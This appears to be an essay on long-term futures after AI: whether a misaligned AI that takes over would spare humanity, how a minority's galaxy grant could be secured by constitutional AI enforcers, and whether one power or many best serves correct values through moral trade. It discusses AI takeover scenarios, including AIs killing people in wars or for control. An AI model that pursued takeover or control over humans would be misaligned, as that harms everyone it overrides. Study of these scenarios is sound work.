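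A single power that cared about people might still not give them what they want. In the discussion of Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano argued that people care a little about what powerless creatures want. Soares replied that, given $5 to help fish, he would rather help them grow into creatures who understood friendship than give them what they wanted. An AI that was slightly fond of people might likewise replace them with something it considered better. Christiano thought this misrepresented how most people help others. He expected that if the fish could object that a plan was as bad as murder, normal people would try something else.

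Human behaviour is only one example of how an intelligent species treats weaker ones, and it gives some support to both men's views. People set aside nature reserves, but also slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms. One commenter would have spent a large part of their own resources to end factory farming, yet would have been content with a future without chickens. Christiano's best reply is that giving up meat would cost people much more than a billionth of their income, so their treatment of chickens doesn't show what they would do if kindness took almost none of their resources.

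A slight interest in people might also be harmful. Another participant asked why an AI with a one-in-a-trillion wish to protect the weak might not have an equally small wish to watch its enemies suffer. Such an AI would keep people alive, but possibly in conditions they considered worse than death. Christiano agreed that an AI might have preferences that conflicted with human interests, but he disputed that complete indifference was the most likely danger.

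The dangers Christiano considers more likely suggest that people would be at greatest risk while a singleton was forming. If several AI systems were at war, one that grew a few days faster by wrecking the Earth might win a much larger share of resources. A weak AI might also kill people because it had no other way to control them. Neither reason would apply to a secure singleton. Soares expected fewer such wars because he thought one AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage. A quick victory would remove one of the main reasons for killing people, but their survival would then depend on a single AI's preferences.

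All the probabilities in this debate are guesses. One person in the same discussion first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people after taking over, and later about 20%. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expects a large fraction of people to die but considers literal extinction unlikely, and warns that the subject is very speculative. Survival alone would also give a satiable group much less than it might hope for. Soares did not rule out a small future for humanity on a spare asteroid, but he thought this mattered little compared with losing nearly everything else.

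### Grants that a ruler could revoke

A minority that received a galaxy would also need to keep it. If a ruler simply allowed people to live there, the ruler or a successor could change the policy at any time. If the chance of this were 1% each century, the grant would have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, but only a 0.004% chance of lasting 100,000 years, roughly the time light takes to cross the galaxy. Even a satiable group could lose nearly all it had hoped for.

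The founders of a singleton could instead write the grant into its constitution and build AI enforcers to uphold it. If the ruler ordered those enforcers to seize the galaxy, they would refuse, although they would obey lawful orders. The ruler would rank below the constitution, but the world would still be a singleton because one system of enforcement would control all of it.

Such a promise would be credible only if nobody could quietly retrain the enforcers or build others without the same restriction. Whoever had that power could revoke the grant, regardless of the constitution. One safeguard would be to give the minority a cryptographic key that the enforcers require for any change to the grant. Another would be to let the minority's own experts inspect the enforcers, as rival states might before signing a treaty. The minority would be in the best position to demand these safeguards while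 it still had weapons, computers or skilled workers that the future ruler needed.

A ruler who had already won could still choose to make a binding commitment. A human dictator who worried about becoming crueller with age, or about a cruel successor, might give up the ability to retrain the enforcers. But the minority could not independently check that the ruler had kept no secret override, so they might not trust the grant even if it were secure.

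The constitution would also have to say who counted as the minority. Otherwise, a ruler could fill the galaxy with new citizens designed to agree to give it back, and they might sincerely hand over the key. The original members could guard against this by storing copies of their minds for the enforcers to consult about any proposed change. The constitution would need to describe the territory just as carefully, or the ruler might strip it of everything useful before the minority arrived.

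A minority with the weapons to defend its galaxy would be safer still, because it would not have to trust the ruler's enforcers. But it would then be an independent power, and the singleton would have ended. A ruler determined to remain supreme would therefore offer constitutional protection at most.

Making a grant more secure would also make mistakes harder to correct. A community might use its galaxy to torture digital minds, and a constitution that forbade all interference would protect the torturers. The founders could make an exception for cruelty, but somebody would have to decide what counted as cruel, and a ruler who controlled that decision could use it to take the galaxy back.

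## What one power or many would mean for a minority with correct values

People who want only a galaxy or two could live well under any ruler willing to give them that much. The outlook is worse for a minority that is right about what makes a future good and cares about what happens in every galaxy. If the rulers disagree with this minority, nearly everything within reach may go to uses of little value. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how humanity might still reach a future close to the best possible one. Their answer depends heavily on how many people hold power and whether they can trade.

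They assume that such futures are a narrow target. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* mentions a model in which the value of the future is the product of how well people do on several independent challenges. If people got halfway on each of five challenges, the future would have only about 3% of its possible value.

### What "correct" means

Moral realists think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone believes, so a few people can be right about morality while everyone else is wrong. Anti-realists deny that there are such facts. MacAskill and Moorhouse concentrate on one anti-realist view, subjectivism. In its simplest form, it holds that one outcome is better than another if you prefer it. More sophisticated forms hold that it is better if you would prefer it after a process of reflection that you accept. On this view, values are correct by somebody's own considered standards,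 so two people can both have correct values while wanting incompatible futures.

For a realist, the minority with correct values is a particular group, though perhaps nobody knows which one. For a subjectivist, almost anyone could be in such a minority, because few others might share the exact values they would reach after long reflection. Subjectivists therefore have a personal reason to care how a world order treats rare values.

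### Why most people may never agree

The simplest way to reach a near-best future would be for most people to discover what is best and try to bring it about. They would have to want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who helps the poor because they care about the poor might not change course if they learned that something else mattered more.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreement of this kind is unlikely whether or not realism is true. If it is true, people may come to share the correct beliefs, but the correct view could be so strange that few would want to act on it. Some philosophers hold that believing an act is wrong always gives some motive to avoid it. If so, people might prefer not to learn what morality demands. Otherwise, they could learn the truth and ignore it, like the many people who believe they should give more to charity but don't.

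If subjectivism is true, people will readily act on their values but have little reason to end up with the same ones. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. If they have to settle ten such questions and have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, they will agree on all ten only 35% of the time.

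Today's moral agreement may be misleading. People with very different aims all want health, wealth and freedom, because these help with almost any aim. Once technology lets people pursue their final aims directly, a life designed for constant bliss may look nothing like one designed to fulfil a person's wishes. Past moral progress is also a doubtful guide to the future. Much of it came from mistreated groups who protested and organized, but chickens can't do either, and a company could design digital minds never to complain.

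In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5–10% of its potential value. He thinks the most likely way to get close to 100% is for some people to find the right values and trade with everyone else.

### How moral trade works

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria cares mainly about animals and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the deal makes the world better.

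Even people with opposing goals can gain from trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Since their gifts would cancel out, both do better by giving the money to Oxfam, a charity they both support. The deal can still work if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the two political gifts as worth the same as a $500 gift to their own side, so giving $2,000 to Oxfam is better if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

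MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to space. Most people might want a pleasant, fairly familiar utopia, while a small group wants as much wellbeing as possible throughout the universe. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the small group takes all the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Suppose the small group is one person in 1,000 and everyone starts with an equal share of 4 billion galaxies, so the group starts with the equivalent of 4 million. By trading its share of the Milky Way for distant galaxies that others care little about, it could end up with nearly all the galaxies.

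The group could do this only because it had something to sell. Ord measures the gains from a trade against what would happen without it. A minority that refuses a bad offer keeps its own resources in a world of many owners, but is left with nothing if one ruler owns everything. Under such a ruler, it also has little to offer in a trade.

Trust is another obstacle. Paul might eat meat in secret, or he might have become a vegetarian anyway, in which case Victoria is paying for nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make contracts that nobody can break, which would prevent cheating. It is less clear how a contract could establish what Paul would have done without the deal.

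A trade that pleases both parties can also be bad by the standards of the correct view. Ord thinks this would be uncommon, since most people's moral views probably cluster near the truth. His argument is weaker if the moral truth is as alien as MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect.

### When both sides want everything

The Milky Way bargain works because the majority's values are satiable. Two groups with linear values both want the distant galaxies, so neither can gain by swapping galaxies. They can gain only by using the same galaxy in a way that suits them both. Suppose each group owns half the galaxies and cares nothing for the other's favourite use. If a shared use gave each group 60% of the value of its favourite, adopting it everywhere would give each 60% of the value it would get from controlling every galaxy, instead of 50%. If the shared use gave only 40%, they would do better using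 their galaxies separately. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that two linear views will often have a shared use that is good enough.

A small linear minority can still achieve a lot if others would give up little by respecting its main concern. Suppose the majority fills its galaxies with digital workers, and treating them well would take 1% of each galaxy's output. A minority with a thousandth of all galaxies could trade those galaxies for good treatment of workers in up to a tenth of the universe. If good treatment took only 0.1%, the same trade could secure it everywhere.

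Groups that all want different things may also share a weak preference. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers people who each care mostly about a private goal but also care slightly about a common good. If each person values a unit spent on the common good at a thousandth of a unit spent on their own goal, nobody will fund it alone. But if 5,000 people each agree to give one unit, each gets back something worth five. With 500 people, each would get back only half a unit's worth, so the deal would fail. Smaller deals can also prevent the larger one. If ten of the 5,000 share a religion and value spending on it at 80% of spending on their private goals, a deal among the ten is worth eight units to each of them, so they will prefer it to the deal worth five.

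### How many people should hold power

Concentrated power blocks moral trade if nobody with the correct values is among the powerful. Suppose one person in 1,000 holds the correct view and chance picks each ruler independently. With *n* rulers, the probability that at least one of them holds it is

1 − 0.999^*n*.

The table compares this with the average share of the future's potential value that is achieved in two cases. In the first, everyone uses only their own resources. In the second, any ruler with the correct view can achieve half of all possible value through trade. A sole ruler with the correct view achieves all of it in both cases.

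| Number of rulers | Chance that at least one holds the correct view | Average value without trade | Average value with trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 32% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 0.1% | 50% |

Without trade, the number of rulers makes no difference on average. One ruler offers a tiny chance of a superb future, while 10,000 rulers would almost certainly make a tiny part of the future superb. More rulers help only if a small share of power can achieve much more than a small share of the possible value.

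Forethought's model adds rivals who compete with the minority for the same resources. The minority wants to fill the universe with flourishing minds of many kinds, the rivals want the distant galaxies for an incompatible purpose, and every other powerholder cares mainly about what happens near home. The minority and its rivals end up dividing the distant galaxies between them. If one person in 10,000 belongs to each group, a single ruler achieves an average of 0.01% of the possible value, 1,000 rulers achieve about 9%, and a million achieve 50%. If the rivals are ten times as common, the average can't rise above about 9%, however many people hold power.

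MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist of the right kind, such people would be about 1% of those competing for distant galaxies. Trade with everyone else would then raise their share from 0.1% to about 1%, far below the 50% in the table.

Forethought's essay on moral diversity weighs several such effects and suggests that between 10,000 and a million powerholders would be best. The range depends on highly uncertain guesses, such as the share of people who would pursue the right values, which the essay puts between one in four and one in a million. The range also doesn't account for the unfairness of concentrated power or the kind of person likely to seize it, both of which favour spreading power more widely.

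These calculations assume that rulers are as different from one another as people chosen at random, but the members of a junta or the directors of an AI company usually have similar backgrounds and may have chosen one another for their views. If 1,000 rulers consist of ten factions of 100 people, and the members of each faction all think alike, the chance that any ruler has the correct values falls from 63% to 1%. People with the correct values may also be less likely to gain power. If they are half as likely as others to become rulers, the chance with 1,000 independent rulers falls to 39%.

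### What a majority can forbid

A place among the rulers doesn't give a minority control, or even much influence. Ord points out that an independent senator who holds the balance of power can trade votes on several government bills for the policy the senator cares about most. But if the government has a comfortable majority, it doesn't need the senator's vote. If only one ruler among 1,000 had correct values, the others would often not need that ruler's vote either.

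Even without a dictator, a majority can also destroy most of the value of the future by banning what a minority values most. In his summary of the argument, MacAskill compares this to the bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. To a hedonist, who thinks only pleasure matters, those countries have arguably banned the best goods money can buy.

Suppose an activity would leave 999 voters one unit worse off each and one voter 10,000 units better off. The voters would ban it by 999 to one. If the lone voter could instead buy permission by paying everyone else two units, it would cost 1,998 units and leave all 1,000 people better off. The minority therefore needs a right to make such offers, or an area of activity where the majority has no say.

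Better voting methods would solve only part of this problem. MacAskill favours alternatives to the usual vote for a single candidate, such as approval voting, in which voters mark every option they find acceptable. A government would learn more about what people want, but the 999 would still not mark the activity they disliked. He also suggests that AI could let voters express their preferences in much more detail. This could help a small minority if the count reflected how strongly people felt.

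### Threats

In a plural world, the minority also risks extortion. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares greatly about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. If he gives in, she spends his resources on things he thinks worthless. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat to show she meant it. Either way, he would probably prefer a world without her.

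Even a few such threats could be disastrous if suffering matters much more than happiness. Suppose people use 99% of resources well and 1% to carry out threats. If a unit of bad cancels a unit of good, the total is 99 − 1 = 98, almost as good as if nobody carried out threats. If a unit of bad weighs a hundred times as much as a unit of good, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than nothing. People with the correct values might also be less willing than others to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

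A singleton could ban these threats everywhere, whereas in a plural world even one power outside the agreement could keep making them. But any law would have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade. Bob's offer to pay Alice to close her cruel farm is a moral trade if she already runs it for profit, but it is extortion if she opened the farm only so that he would pay. Ord notes a milder form of this problem, in which someone starts eating meat hoping that others will pay him to stop. A court would need to know what Alice would have done if Bob had never existed, which is the same fact that is hard to establish in moral trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that the different groups would all accept a legal system able to prevent threats, or that it would last.

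Preventing threats also doesn't prevent cruelty. A sole ruler who wanted to run cruel farms could do so without threatening Bob.

Having more independent powers also makes it more likely that one of them will do irreparable damage. Forethought considers powerholders who might start a wasteful race to expand through space or try to trigger a physical disaster that would destroy the universe. If one person in a million would do such a thing, the chance that at least one powerholder would is about 1% with 10,000 powerholders and 63% with a million. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person acting alone could do so much harm, because the others could demand verifiable promises before letting anyone leave the solar system. But to enforce that demand, they would need joint control of every departure, which is one of the main powers of a singleton.

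### Whether a ruler would find the truth

Some people trust a single ruler to reach the correct view eventually. MacAskill was surprised by how many people he spoke to, even some who leaned towards anti-realism, thought a world ruled by one person would still have a good chance of a near-best future. Someone in the discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* makes a similar case, arguing that human brains are much alike, that people's moral views have already converged considerably, and that most selfish wishes concern a person's own life rather than the use of distant matter. If good values attract everyone who reflects properly, it may not matter much who is in charge.

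A secure ruler would also have less reason to be cruel than past dictators, who feared the people around them. An honest superintelligent adviser would not mislead the ruler the way frightened officials often misled those dictators, and the ruler would have centuries to think.

But the ruler would not have to spend those centuries on moral philosophy. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask how to achieve their goals rather than whether those goals are mistaken. They also imagine someone who is buying their partner a birthday present and suspects that, after ages of reflection, they would no longer think their partner deserved special treatment. Few people would cancel the present for that reason. A ruler might similarly accept that a wiser version of themselves would use the galaxies differently, and still prefer their current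 plans. Forethought thinks that regular argument with equals would improve a ruler's thinking, and that going from one powerholder to between ten and 100 would bring most of this benefit.

Optimism that powerholders would find correct values through reflection does not by itself favour a single ruler. Suppose a secure ruler has a 30% chance of finding the correct view and acting on it. If powerholders in a plural world could reflect equally well, about 30% of them would do the same. Without trade, both worlds would achieve 30% of the possible value on average, and with trade the plural world would probably do better. Such optimism favours a singleton only if competition would leave rivals too little time to reflect, or if their threats and wars would destroy more value than trade created.

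A minority convinced that it was right might instead try to become the ruler itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply with some rough arithmetic. Suppose people's values never converge, you have a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you controlled everything. Making yourself a hundred times as powerful would raise this to about a millionth. Now suppose values do converge widely, so that a future in which humanity survives would achieve 10% of its potential. Raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 would gain just as much, and they think someone who devoted their life to this could raise it by more. Their reply doesn't work for the person whose ambitions matter most here, someone who could realistically take over the world.

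### Whether good enough is enough

Much of this argument depends on how bad it would be to miss the best possible future. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the EA Forum in 2026, a reader objected to comparing humanity's task to a voyage to a small, distant island. The reader saw society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, and thought people should improve the ship. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves think the voyage will probably fail. Steady improvement might never achieve the best possible future, but it could lead to one far better than the present.

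Moorhouse had granted part of this in answer to another reader, saying that a future with only a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value could still be wildly better than the present, and that the joy and freedom in it would be real. If that would be good enough, the choice between one power and many depends less on whether a few people with exactly the right values have a say, and more on which is more likely to avoid war and cruelty.

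He also described people who care mainly about their own part of the universe, provided that nothing morally repugnant happens elsewhere. They might get what they want through trade even if others controlled nearly everything. But he suspected that people who want the future to remain recognizably human might disagree more deeply with those who would welcome successors with very different values. Separate territories might satisfy both groups, but a single ruler would be tempted to choose for everyone.

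### A single power with many owners

A singleton doesn't have to own everything it governs. Under its constitution, it could divide the galaxies among many people, enforce their contracts, and ban threats, while leaving owners free to use or trade what they had. A minority with correct values could then buy distant galaxies, as it could in a world with many powers, and would be better protected against extortion.

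Such an order would probably have to begin with whoever builds superintelligence. MacAskill argues that a project to build it could turn into something like a world government without anyone planning it, because the project's board would decide whom the AI obeyed. He therefore prefers that several countries run the project, or a single country that spreads power widely among its institutions.

The minority's prospects would depend on the first division of property, as they would if star systems were easy to defend. With equal shares, a minority of one person in 1,000 would again get 4 million galaxies, but it might get none if whoever reached a galaxy first kept it. MacAskill doesn't claim to know the right answer. He asks what future generations and digital people should receive, and whether owners may create beings who suffer terribly.

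Because nobody yet knows how to settle these questions, he recommends that new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with an interim agreement and started negotiating a permanent one five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

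Expiry dates would give people a chance to correct mistakes, but they would also give the majority repeated chances to abolish the minority's rights. If those rights came up for renewal every 20 years, with a 5% chance of rejection each time, they would have an 8% chance of lasting 1,000 years. The constitution could instead make property rights permanent and let only the rules for collective decisions expire. That would protect a minority that had received a fair share at the start, but would not help one that had received nothing.
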